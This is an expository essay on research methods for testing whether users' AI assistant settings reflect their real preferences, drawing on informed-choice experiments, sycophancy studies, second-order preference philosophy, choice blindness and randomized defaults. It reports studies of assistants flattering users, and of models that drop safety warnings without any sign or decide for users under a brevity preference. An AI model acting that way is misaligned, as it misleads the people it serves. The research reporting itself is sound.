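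Researchers can separate the two kinds of change by asking about each context on both occasions. For example, they could ask users to choose between Friendly and Efficient, once for work and once for personal advice, then repeat both questions a month later. The figures below are invented, and the last column applies the error correction from above.

| Comparison | Gave different answers | After correction |
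|---|---|---|
| Same context, asked again at once | 18% | 0% |
| Same context, a month later | 22% | 6% |
| Different contexts, same day | 35% | 27% |
| Different contexts, a month apart | 37% | 30% |

Here, about 6 percent of users changed their minds, and 27 percent wanted a different personality for each context. Researchers who asked about work first and personal advice later would have found a corrected rate of 30 percent, and might have concluded that personality preferences are unstable.

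ChatGPT applies its personality setting to all chats, so the 27 percent will have the wrong one some of the time, whichever they choose. Researchers should record what these users want in each context instead of counting them as undecided, because a company could meet their preferences by letting them choose a personality for each kind of chat.

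## Experiments that inform users before they choose

A user who turns off ChatGPT's memory because she wrongly thinks this stops OpenAI from training on her chats may make the same choice a month later, so asking her again won't reveal the mistake. An informed-choice experiment can reveal such mistakes by giving a random half of users an accurate explanation to read before everyone chooses. If 60 percent of the uninformed users leave training on but only 50 percent of the informed ones do, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the explanation caused the difference. At least 10 percent of users would then have left training on only because they didn't know, or weren't thinking about, the facts in the explanation.

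The true figure can be higher, because information can also move people the other way. Researchers can measure both changes by asking each user before and after the explanation. Suppose 22 percent switch training from on to off and 12 percent switch it from off to on. The share with training on falls by only 10 points, though 34 percent of users changed their answer. Some of them would have changed it without learning anything, by mistake or because they didn't care. If 8 percent of a control group change their answer after reading something irrelevant, roughly 26 percent of users first made a choice that depended on missing information.

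### An experiment with light bulbs

The clearest example is an economics study of light bulbs. In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) asked whether Americans bought incandescent bulbs because they liked them or because they overlooked the cost of electricity. Each of the 1,533 participants had $10 to spend on either one compact fluorescent bulb or a pack of four incandescents. Both packages sold online for about $4. Most participants chose between them at 15 pairs of prices, read two screens of information, and then made the same 15 choices again. The researchers carried out one of the choices at random and mailed the bulbs, so participants had a reason to answer truthfully.

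The informed group read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb, including electricity. They also worked out the $40 difference in a short quiz. The control group read about sales trends and the number of bulbs in American buildings. When both packages cost the same, about 77 percent of the informed group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The information raised the extra amount people would pay for the fluorescent bulb by an average of $2.30.

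Nearly a quarter of the informed group still preferred incandescents at equal prices, and many would have paid much more for them. Allcott and Taubinsky concluded that ignorance and inattention alone didn't justify banning the bulbs. By the same reasoning, if an explanation led 10 percent of users to turn training off, that would be a reason to explain the setting better, but not to stop everyone else from leaving it on.

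To treat the whole effect as a measure of ignorance, researchers have to assume that the information is what Allcott and Taubinsky call a "pure nudge", which informs everyone who was uninformed, draws their full attention to the costs, and does nothing else. They regard this assumption as perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. Their information didn't inform everyone, since only about 30 percent of the group that received it gave roughly the right savings in a survey at the end. The effect was 34 percent larger among the people who did, which suggests that the average effect understates how much ignorance mattered, although people who remember a figure may also differ from others in other ways.

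A second experiment, in a large home improvement shop, found no significant effect of information on sales, and probably ruled out an increase of more than about 5 points. Shoppers in the control group may have found the facts on their own, or the shoppers who were given them may have had too much else to look at. So if a company adds two sentences to its settings page and sees no change, it can't conclude that its users already understood the setting.

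### Knowledge, attitude and action

*A measure of informed choice* (Marteau, Dormandy and Michie, 2001) gives medical researchers a way to judge whether a particular person's choice was informed. It defines an informed choice as one that rests on relevant knowledge, fits the person's values, and leads to action. The measure has eight questions about knowledge and four about attitude, and it records whether the person took the medical test on offer. For a training switch, researchers could give users a short quiz, ask how they feel about training, and look up the actual setting. Here are four invented users.

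| User | Knowledge | Attitude to training | Setting | Informed choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Passes the quiz | Against | Off | Yes |
| Omar | Passes the quiz | In favour | On, the default | Yes |
| Ines | Passes the quiz | Against | On, the default | No, she hasn't acted on her view |
| Paul | Thinks memory needs training to be on | In favour | On, the default | No, he lacks relevant knowledge |

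Omar, Ines and Paul would look identical in the company's logs. The direct comparison method counts Ines as a known mismatch, and a button might be all she needs. Paul's setting agrees with his attitude, but he may favour training only because he doesn't want to lose memory. That method can't show what he would think if he knew the two settings were separate. Researchers would have to tell him and ask again, as an informed-choice experiment does.

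Researchers shouldn't replace the knowledge quiz with a question about whether users feel informed. *Developing a measure of informed choice in cancer screening*, a thesis, reports that people's attitudes strongly predicted how informed they felt, while their knowledge of the risks and benefits did not. A user who is keen on training may likewise feel informed about it without having read anything about it.

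More knowledge doesn't always change what people do. Mann, Kellar and colleagues (2010), in *Impact of informed-choice invitations on diabetes screening knowledge, attitude and intentions*, describe a trial in which more informative invitations improved people's knowledge of diabetes screening without affecting attendance. By Marteau and colleagues' standard, more of those people may have made an informed choice. The similar attendance rates would suggest that ignorance had made little difference to people's decisions, unless similar numbers had changed their minds in each direction. Likewise, an explanation of training could help users understand the setting better without leading them to change it, which would suggest that their original choices already matched their considered preferences.

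### Showing people their settings

Researchers can inform users with a description, a guided tour or a trial. A description states what each option does, which suits the training setting because it feels the same on or off. A tour takes users through the settings in their own accounts and suits people who have never opened the settings page. A trial lets users try each option for a while and suits personality settings, which are hard to describe.

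The best-known tour of settings was of Facebook's, so its results apply to AI assistants only by analogy. In *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) went through the settings for news feed, notifications, messages and adverts with 35 people, asking about each setting in turn. 33 people (94 percent) changed at least one. About 80 percent changed something in the advertising preferences, and 14 people stopped Facebook from choosing adverts using data from partners or its other products.

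With so many settings, it is unsurprising that a high share of participants changed at least one, as with the errors that Lowens and colleagues counted. There was also no control group, so some people may have made changes simply because a researcher kept asking whether they wanted to. The result therefore doesn't show that nearly everyone had a setting they didn't want. A better study would give a random half of participants the same time alone with the settings page, and report the share who changed each setting.

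The tour also left some people misinformed, because Hsu and colleagues explained a setting only if someone asked or was plainly confused. Eight people (23 percent) wrongly thought that their changes to the advertising settings would reduce the number of adverts. They knew about the settings but didn't understand them, so they would fail the knowledge part of Marteau and colleagues' measure. People were also unlikely to change settings they didn't understand, so the tour may have missed unwanted settings as well as prompting mistaken changes.

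Facebook was replacing its notification settings page during the study. All 13 people who saw the old page changed something on it, compared with about 20 percent of those who saw the new one. Hsu and colleagues suggest that people looked at each setting less carefully on the new page because it had more settings. Facebook didn't assign the pages at random, and 13 people is a small group, but the gap is large enough that the layout probably mattered. Two tours of the same assistant could therefore produce very different results if one showed the memory setting alone and the other showed it among 40 settings.

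### Trying out a flattering assistant

In two studies from 2026, people talked to AI assistants that differed in sycophancy, the tendency to affirm whatever the user thinks. Their results seem to conflict on whether people like sycophancy.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 American adults describe a personal problem and discuss it for three turns with each of three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, another challenged them and a third was neutral. When asked which version they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who picked another version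 to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people, if anything, liked a more sycophantic assistant less. Its 1,510 participants each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or deciding how much to give a stranger. In most conditions, they discussed the task with a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the answer they were leaning toward. Participants asked for the same chatbot again about 65 percent of the time, but 1.5 percentage points less often if it was the more sycophantic one, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rated it less useful and less enjoyable, and those differences were tiny but statistically significant.

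The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Someone upset about a friend may mainly want to feel understood, whereas someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number. The stakes also differed. Most of the economic tasks involved real money, so bad advice could cost participants money, and their choice of chatbot had a small chance of determining which one they got later. Ibrahim and colleagues asked only which version people would want to continue with. Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, because half of Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot conversations also used GPT-4o and the other half used the newer GPT-5.2. People preferred GPT-5.2 by 5.6 points, so the model mattered more to them than the extra sycophancy.

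The most important difference is probably what each study compared. Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral version by removing validating language from the replies in a second step, so it was less affirming than an ordinary chatbot and may also have sounded a little stilted. Conlon and Schwardmann started from an ordinary chatbot that was already sycophantic. Of the points it raised, 62 percent supported the way the user was leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more sycophantic version. Both results could be right, because people may want an assistant to be fairly affirming, but no more so than today's assistants. Researchers could test this by giving the same people a neutral, an ordinary and an extra-sycophantic version, both for a personal problem and for a paid task.

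A trial of ChatGPT's personalities could go wrong in the same way. If participants compare Friendly with Cynical, most may pick Friendly, but this wouldn't show that they prefer it to Default. The trial needs to include the options users really have and let participants use them for their usual tasks.

### What a label leaves out

Some effects of a setting are hard to notice even after trying it. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how five AI models answered questions about 100 everyday decisions when their saved memory included the line "Prefers short, simple answers". In a typical question, a user whose saved facts mentioned an attached garage asked where to set up a generator out of the rain. A good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide, even though the user didn't ask about it.

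The share of answers that left out at least one item that could change the decision or protect the user was 4 to 16 percent without the saved preference and 12 to 64 percent with it, depending on the model. Between 78 and 96 percent of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Some models also began to make choices for the user. When asked whether to fly or take the train to Edinburgh with two young children, one model told the user to take the train. Models made the choice in at most 3 percent of replies to questions of this kind without the preference, and in 3 to 38 percent with it.

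A user who asks for short answers presumably expects to lose some detail. She can't learn from the label that the lost detail may include a safety warning, or that she won't be able to tell when one is missing. A short answer can still include the warning. Even the model with the worst results overall kept a warning about the generator in a 23-word answer.

Cahyono tested a line in saved memory rather than a preset such as ChatGPT's Efficient, and wrote the questions so that the user never mentioned the danger, so the rates for ordinary questions are probably lower. The results also varied so much between models that an accurate description of the setting in one assistant could be badly wrong for another, or for the same assistant after an update.

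To inform people about a setting for short answers, researchers could show a random half of participants some pairs of answers, one full and one short, with any missing warnings marked. The other half would see only the setting's label. If fewer people choose short answers after seeing the pairs than after seeing only the label, the label left out something they cared about. The researchers should draw the pairs at random from the assistant's real answers, because a selection of the most dangerous omissions would put almost anyone off. Letting people try the setting would inform them poorly, because they would like the quick, correct replies without seeing what was missing.

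### Setting a dial or choosing between examples

ChatGPT's controls for warmth and enthusiasm have a related problem, since a user can't tell how much difference "more" will make until she sees a reply. One solution is to infer the setting from her choices between example replies. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with a slider, using an experimental chatbot that could lean towards, say, budget or luxury gifts. Fourteen people first rated their preferences. In one version, they then set a slider that ran from −100 to 100. In another, they compared pairs of replies for two or three rounds while the program narrowed down the setting.

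Both methods got the direction right 86 percent of the time. The slider came closer to people's ratings, with an average error of 27.8 points, compared with 41.4 for the example pairs. But participants had already rated the same preference numerically before they used the slider, so they may partly have been repeating that rating. The chatbot's replies followed people's ratings more closely with the example pairs (a correlation of 0.59) than with the slider (0.46). The example pairs were also the only method that left people significantly more satisfied than an ordinary chatbot did.

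It is unclear why the example pairs did so well. The settings they produced had almost no correlation with what the chatbot later said (0.04), and one man whose choices put him at −75, close to the budget end, kept asking for luxury options such as diamond studs. Only three people said they were most likely to use this version again, compared with six for the slider. With 14 participants, the study is too small to show which method is better. Bo and colleagues suggest that a combination may work best. For example, an assistant could use a few pairs of replies to suggest a level of warmth, then show it on a slider that the user can correct.

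One participant thought that a user and an AI probably define the same word differently. That is a good reason for researchers to include examples in any description of a personality, even if they don't use the examples to calculate a setting.

### When the information itself steers people

Any explanation has an order, a tone and a length, so it can act as a frame. Suppose two texts give the same two facts in opposite orders: Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years, and chats help to improve Claude. If 50 percent of users leave training on after reading the text that starts with the five-year limit, and 56 percent after reading the other, the 6-point gap comes from the order. If 60 percent of uninformed users leave it on, researchers should report that information lowers the share by 4 to 10 points, depending on the text.

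The choice of facts may also matter. Allcott and Taubinsky showed some of their informed participants a second screen about the drawbacks of fluorescent bulbs, which contain mercury and take longer to warm up. The estimated effect of information differed by only 35 cents with and without this screen. But the margin of error was about $1.10 either way, so the drawbacks could have reduced the effect by up to about $1.45, more than half of the $2.30 average.

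Even a balanced text draws attention to its subject, so someone who has just read about data retention may give it more weight than she usually would. Researchers could test for this by having some participants choose immediately and others the next day, after retaking the quiz. If the next-day participants who still know the facts choose as uninformed users do, the effect in the first group may have come from temporarily heightened attention. An explanation also provides far less than the full information that some philosophers' accounts of preference require, so the experiment can show only the effect of the facts the researchers included.

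Participants may also try to please the researcher. A user who has just read a university's explanation of AI training may guess that she is supposed to turn it off. Allcott and Taubinsky checked for this in three ways:

- They compared people who had read about the drawbacks with people who hadn't, since the drawbacks made it less obvious that the researchers wanted to promote fluorescent bulbs.
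- They asked participants what they thought the study was for, and got widely varying answers.
- They tested whether information had a larger effect on people who tend to adjust their behaviour to suit others, and found no evidence that it did.

They also had some participants choose only after reading the information, in case the others stuck to their first answers to seem consistent. The two groups' choices didn't differ significantly. A study of AI settings could copy all of these checks. It could also apply each choice to the participant's real account, so that anyone who turned memory off to please the researcher would lose the feature.

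A short trial has a different weakness, which is that it reveals only short-term effects. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. The effects were small, but a three-turn conversation could not have revealed them. Kirk and colleagues' four-week study of warm models suggests that a first impression may also exaggerate an assistant's appeal.

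Longer trials would help, though a user still might not connect a dull evening with friends to the assistant she has been confiding in. Researchers could combine a trial with a description. After trying all three versions, a random half of participants would read what happened to people who used each one for three weeks, including that they felt more understood by the sycophantic AI. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether such warnings change people's preferences. If about 55 percent still picked the sycophantic version, it would be much harder to argue that they choose it only because they don't know its possible effects.

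## Interviews about second-order preferences

A user can know how a flattering assistant may affect her, choose it anyway, and wish she didn't want it. For example, a short story writer might keep ChatGPT on Friendly because it praises her drafts, but wish she wanted blunt criticism. Her setting would count as a match on the other tests because she would choose Friendly again next month, even if fully informed. To find the conflict, researchers have to ask her how she feels about her preference for praise.

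### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have a certain desire. Second-order preferences are likewise preferences about one's own preferences. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug, to understand them better, but does not want to take it. Similarly, someone might wish she found the Cynical personality as funny as her colleagues do, without wanting to use it.

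Frankfurt also compares three addicts who all take the drug. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about whether his craving moves him to act. The third is delighted to be addicted and would try to revive the craving if it faded.

Three users of Friendly could differ in the same way. The short story writer is in conflict. Another user enjoys the praise and has never wondered whether she should, so she is indifferent. A third endorses her taste for praise because the praise keeps her writing. The indifferent user doesn't care whether she has this taste, but she may care a great deal about the setting and be annoyed if someone changes it to Efficient.

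### Does the higher wish win?

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) argues that a second-order desire is still only a desire. Adding it to a conflict gives the person one more desire to weigh, but no reason to side with it. On this view, the writer's wish for criticism doesn't show that she really wants criticism, or that her enjoyment of praise is a weakness. She might also have a third-order wish to stop reproaching herself for liking praise. If higher-order desires always took priority, that wish would overrule her wish for criticism, and a fourth-order desire could overrule it in turn.

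Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and answered that a person can end it by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. If a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, he has no further question about whether he wants to want that. Watson found this arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to consider any higher-order desires. And if commitment is what matters, a person can commit herself directly to a course of action without forming any desire about her desires. Decisiveness is also hard to interpret in an interview, because users may sound decisive when they are just tired of being asked.

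Watson's own account distinguishes what people desire from what they value. A person's values are the principles and aims that she would describe, in a calm moment and without deceiving herself, as part of a good and defensible life. On this view, the writer's wish for criticism has authority if it comes from something she values, such as writing well. But the wish may instead come from an idea she picked up, that serious people want criticism. Watson gives the similar example of someone who was brought up to think that divorce is always wrong and still feels averse to it, though she sees no justification for staying married.

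Second-order preferences can still be useful evidence despite these arguments. Watson accepts that a person's reasons for doing something are also reasons for wanting the desire to do it to win out over competing desires. A second-order preference is therefore often a sign of what someone values, even if it has no authority of its own. Researchers can use it to detect a conflict, but they have to ask for the person's reasons before deciding how much weight to give it.

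### Five questions

An interview could use these questions, in this order.

| Question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| What did you pick? | To check whether she knows her setting before anyone tells her |
| What drew you to it? | To learn what she liked about it, in her own words |
| Do you want to be someone who picks it? | To ask for her second-order preference |
| Would you lock it? | To see whether she wants to restrict her own later choices |
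| Would you recommend it to a friend like you? | To ask which option she thinks is worth choosing |

The middle question can sound like an accusation. The interviewer can soften it by saying that some people are glad they like a setting, some wish they didn't, and many have never thought about it. She should also avoid words like "flattering" unless the user says them first.

Interviewers can usefully follow up by asking whether the user would lose anything if she stopped enjoying the setting. Watson contrasts two men who avoid sex. One thinks sex is worthwhile but values celibacy more, so he knows he is giving something up. The other thinks his desires are the devil's work and sees no loss in abstaining. Similarly, a writer who would miss her AI's praise is trading one thing she values against another, and might be happy with praise on some days and criticism on others. If she wouldn't miss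 it, she has a stronger reason to want to be rid of her desire for it.

For the lock question, the interviewer can offer to lock the personality setting for a month. She should offer to lock each option separately and let the user refuse them all, since someone happy with Friendly may still want to be free to change it.

The question about a friend makes it easier to give an unflattering answer, because the user isn't talking about herself. But she may have in mind a friend who differs from her, so the interviewer should ask why she would recommend that option.

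### Coding the answers

Researchers should decide what counts as each pattern before they read any transcripts. These rules would work for a user who has Friendly:

- **Endorsement:** she is glad to be someone who picks Friendly, can say why, and wouldn't lock a different personality or recommend one to a friend like her.
- **Conflict:** she wishes she didn't pick Friendly, and would either lock a different personality or recommend one.
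- **Indifference:** she has no view about whether she wants to be someone who picks Friendly, and doesn't want a lock.

Anything else counts as unsettled, for example if she wishes she didn't pick Friendly but would lock it and recommend it. A wish alone doesn't count as a conflict because it is too easy to express.

Two people should code every transcript separately, without knowing what the researchers hope to find. They first need a codebook that they both understand the same way. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had two researchers independently code the same randomly chosen interview, revise the codebook, and repeat this with another interview. The codebook grew from 17 to 30 detailed codes before they applied it to all the interviews.

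Researchers can then measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each find 60 endorsements, 20 conflicts and 20 cases of indifference in the same 100 interviews. They agree on 80 interviews (52 endorsements, 14 conflicts and 14 cases of indifference). If they had assigned the labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed 44 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

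This overall figure doesn't show how often the coders disagreed about conflict, the pattern that matters most. At least one coder saw a conflict in 26 interviews, but both saw one in only 14. The researchers should report that between 14 and 26 percent of users were in conflict, or write clearer rules and have new coders recode the interviews. Coders can discuss their disagreements only after kappa is calculated from their original codes.

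### People who limit their own phone use

Usage data can hide these conflicts. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan describe a party guest who finishes a bowl of chips. The host assumes she wants more and refills it. She finishes it again, and goes home wishing she had eaten less. A company that makes its assistant more flattering because users chat longer with a flattering one may be making the same mistake as the host.

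If the guest had asked the host to take the bowl away, her conflict would have shown in her behaviour. The best evidence that people ask for limits on themselves comes from research on phone use, so it applies to AI settings only by analogy. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. A random group could also use the app to set daily time limits on their other apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people who reached a limit couldn't override it immediately.

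Without being paid to, 78 percent of participants set limits low enough to restrict their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Having the limit-setting feature reduced participants' use of social media, web browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

Someone who pays to restrict herself seems to want not to act on one of her desires, which is close to what Frankfurt describes. But the economists explain the result as a conflict over time, in which people use their phones more today than they would have chosen in advance. They didn't ask whether anyone wished to be rid of the desire to scroll. A student might love Instagram, be glad that she does, and still set a limit before her exams.

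The conflict also varied widely between people. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), the same economists estimate that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They also say the limits would probably have had less effect if the surveys hadn't guided people through setting them. Likewise, if an interviewer walks users through locking a setting, more of them will probably want a lock.

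Fewer people may want locks for an assistant's personality than for phone use. A person trying to use Instagram less has to resist it many times a day. The writer could switch to Candid once and leave it there, although she would have to resist switching back whenever the assistant criticised a story she was proud of.

### Do people who want limits have a conflict?

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, give a good reason for doubt. In an experiment with 1,248 people, they offered contracts to commit to a certain level of gym attendance, with no financial gain for those who signed. About half of the people who took a contract for going more often also took one for going less often, and it is hard to see why many people would want both.

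Some people may have misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, and others may have accepted because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Carrera and colleagues also found little connection between taking a contract and other measures of self-control problems. When they made people more aware of these problems, demand for the contracts fell, although people who know they have a problem should presumably want more help with it.

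Allcott and colleagues reply that their result is harder to dismiss because their participants set and kept limits over 12 weeks, whereas the gym study measured a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. They add that people who used the limits more also tended to show other signs of wanting to cut down, and that participants' valuations of a separate bonus for using their phones less implied even larger self-control problems.

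The point about time is fairly convincing. A limit that restricts someone keeps interrupting her, which gives her a regular reason to remove it, so people who set one only to please the researchers would probably have removed it within a few weeks. Inertia may still explain part of the 78 percent, since a limit stays in place until someone changes it.

A lock question in a single interview is more like the gym contracts, so the interviewer should offer a lock on each option. Suppose 40 of 100 Friendly users accept a lock on Candid, but 20 of them also accept a lock on Friendly. Those 20 answers are probably noise or politeness, and only the other 20 users have shown a consistent wish to restrict themselves. Researchers could also use a real but less strict lock. Allcott and colleagues randomly gave some participants limits that they could extend after a delay of two, five or 20 minutes. A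 personality lock could work the same way, with any change taking effect the next day. If a user kept such a lock for a month, that would be much better evidence of conflict than her saying in an interview that she would like one.

### Young adults and low-quality news

Kim and colleagues looked for a gap between what young Americans engage with and what they want to see. They gave people aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided 10 coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers recorded a gap if someone engaged with a type of low-quality news but gave it one coin or none. They judged quality mainly by ratings of the sources, so participants didn't necessarily think the posts were low-quality.

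The final 20 participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but engaged with them no more than with low-quality ones. This doesn't show how common such gaps are, because Kim and colleagues excluded everyone who didn't have one. They excluded only four people for this reason, but their test made gaps easy to find, even in people with no preference between good and bad sources. Someone who spread her coins as evenly as possible would give six of the eight posts one coin each, and would have a gap if she engaged with low-quality news of one of those types.

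There can also be a gap between what people engage with and what they want to see without any inner conflict. Someone might open a conspiracy post to laugh at it and still not want more of them. One participant described liking a conspiracy post once and then getting a flood of similar ones, which sounds more like a feed giving too much weight to one like than a person failing to resist temptation. In interviews, participants mostly blamed the gap on feeds that rank posts by engagement. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why they engaged with low-quality posts in a feed that the researchers had put together.

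The evidence on flattering AI has a similar limit. Some of the people who preferred Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic assistant may have wished they preferred a more useful one, but the study did not include a question about this.

### Defending choices they never made

Interviews assume that people can accurately explain their own choices. In the original 2005 choice-blindness experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between faces, then secretly swapped their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. When they missed one, they gave confident, detailed reasons for a choice they had not made.

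Wu tried the same thing with AI answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers and picked the better one in each pair. Four times per person, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked why they had chosen it. In 91 percent of the 200 swaps, they didn't say anything was wrong. One person had picked an answer explaining that the planet Venus may be why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, this person praised the other answer as specific and accurate, though it said Lucifer was a planet.

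The 91 percent probably overstates how often people missed the swaps. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the person explicitly objected, and some explanations fitted the original choice better than the swapped one. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swaps described them in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have stayed quiet out of politeness or self-doubt. In an interview, though, a mistake that the user notices but doesn't correct is nearly as harmful as one the user misses.

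People in Wu's study also had little reason to care which answer was better. Wu reports that participants in earlier research on moral attitudes noticed 33 to 50 percent of swaps. Users would probably notice even more if the swaps involved a personality they had talked to every day for months. But someone who clicked through a training pop-up a year ago remembers little about her choice, so she could easily defend whichever answer an interviewer attributes to her.

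Choice blindness is mainly a problem for findings that users endorse their settings. If people defend whatever an interviewer presents as their choice, many will seem to endorse settings they never picked. A user who says she wishes she didn't want her setting goes against that tendency, so her answer is somewhat better evidence, unless she is trying to say something interesting for the interviewer.

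Researchers could measure the problem in a trial with a test account. Participants would pick a personality, and the interviewer would tell a few of them, chosen at random, that they had picked a different one. If 70 percent endorsed their real choice and 60 percent endorsed one they had never made, endorsement would be very weak evidence of what people want. The researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards, as Wu did, and let people withdraw their data. They should also avoid such swaps on real accounts, because swaps can change what people want. Wu cites experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices, and others in which reversing their stated political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote.

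### Safeguards and remaining doubts

The simplest safeguard is for the interviewer to ask the user to name her setting before mentioning it, then check her answer against her account. The interviewer can then show example replies from every personality side by side. Wu's participants couldn't see the two answers together when they explained their choice, which probably made the swaps harder to notice.

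Wu suggests asking people to state their criteria before they choose, and checking whether their choices are consistent, but tested neither idea. For a personality setting, users could write down what they want from an assistant before they open the menu. If the writer put "honest comments on my stories" and then picked Friendly for its praise, researchers would have evidence of a conflict that doesn't depend on her memory. Her criteria could still be wrong, since people misjudge what drives their choices, as Lai and colleagues found with AI writing help.

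None of this shows whether a second-order preference is the user's own or just something she thinks she ought to say. Offering her a real lock on the setting helps, because accepting it limits her later choices, but people may also accept a lock to live up to an image of themselves. Asking for her reasons helps only if she can tell whether the preference is her own.

The interview may also create the conflict it finds. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said that taking part had made them realise that their TikTok-style feed wasn't always what they cared about. They may have discovered a preference they already had, or formed one on the spot. A different interviewer could ask again a month later, without mentioning the earlier answers. If the writer still wishes she wanted criticism, the wish has at least lasted beyond the first interview, though that interview may have caused it.

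## Comparing choices under different defaults

A company can also learn about users' preferences without asking them, by randomly varying the default. It could give half its new users an assistant with training on and the other half one with training off, let everyone change the setting, and check the settings a month later. A user who changed the setting probably wants the value she picked, since changing it took some effort. Those who kept the default may want it or may never have thought about it. But because the defaults were assigned at random, the company can use each group to estimate how the other would have behaved under the opposite default.

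The method comes from economics, and the main experiment described here is about cookie banners, so everything about AI settings is an extension.

### Four assumptions

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, worked out what such data can show about a choice between two options. Let D be 1 if a training switch starts on and 0 if it starts off. Y(1) is what a user would choose if the switch started on, and Y(0) is what she would choose if it started off, where 1 means sharing her data and 0 means refusing. Y* is the option she prefers. Researchers see only one of Y(1) and Y(0) for each user, and never Y*.

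| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Frame separability | The default doesn't change which option a user prefers to end up with | Y* does not depend on D |
| Frame exogeneity | The default a user gets is unrelated to how she would choose under either one | (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ D |
| Consistency principle | If she would choose the same option under both defaults, she prefers it | If Y(0) = Y(1), then Y = Y* |
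| Frame monotonicity | A default never pushes anyone towards the opposite option | Y(1) ≥ Y(0) |

Goldin and Reck apply economists' usual assumption, that people prefer what they choose, only to consistent choosers. It can't be true of everyone if the default changes people's choices but not their preferences.

### From 65 and 40 percent to a range

In their invented example, an internet company wants to use customers' data to target adverts. When sharing is the default, 65 percent of customers share. When it isn't, 40 percent do. The argument then takes four steps:

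1. The 40 percent who share when they have to opt in would also share if sharing were the default, by monotonicity.
2. When sharing is the default, 35 percent opt out. They would also refuse if refusing were the default.
3. Together, these consistent choosers make up 75 percent of customers. The other 25 percent take whichever option is the default.
4. Of the consistent choosers, 0.40 / 0.75, or about 53 percent, prefer sharing.

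Writing Ȳ(1) and Ȳ(0) for the shares who choose sharing under each default, the general formula is:

share of consistent choosers who prefer sharing = Ȳ(0) / (Ȳ(0) + 1 − Ȳ(1))

Each customer needs to face only one default, because random assignment lets researchers take the 40 percent from one group and the 35 percent from the other. The method describes groups, but it often can't classify individuals. When sharing is the default, 65 percent of customers share. They include the 25 percent of all customers who are only following the default, whose records look the same as those of the other sharers.

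To get the share of all customers who prefer sharing, let s be the share of the default followers who do:

share of all customers who prefer sharing = 0.40 + 0.25s

We can't infer s from the choices, and it could be anything from 0 to 1. The proportion who prefer sharing therefore lies between 40 and 65 percent, so we can't tell whether it is a majority.

### The people who follow the default

Consistent choosers end up with the same setting whichever default the company picks, though some have to make the small effort of changing it. The default decides the outcome only for the other 25 percent, who follow it, so a company choosing a default most needs to know what these followers want. If s is the fraction of followers who want to share, the proportion of all customers with a setting they don't want is 0.25 × (1 − s) when sharing is the default and 0.25 × s when refusing is. These two mismatch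 rates add up to 25 percentage points, much as the effect of removing the reject button in Nouwens and colleagues' experiment implied a minimum total. If only a fifth of the followers want to share, the mismatch rate is 20 percent with sharing as the default and 5 percent with refusing as the default.

People who follow the default may not prefer sharing at the same 53 percent rate as everyone else. They may be busier, less informed or less concerned about the outcome, and any of these could be associated with different preferences.

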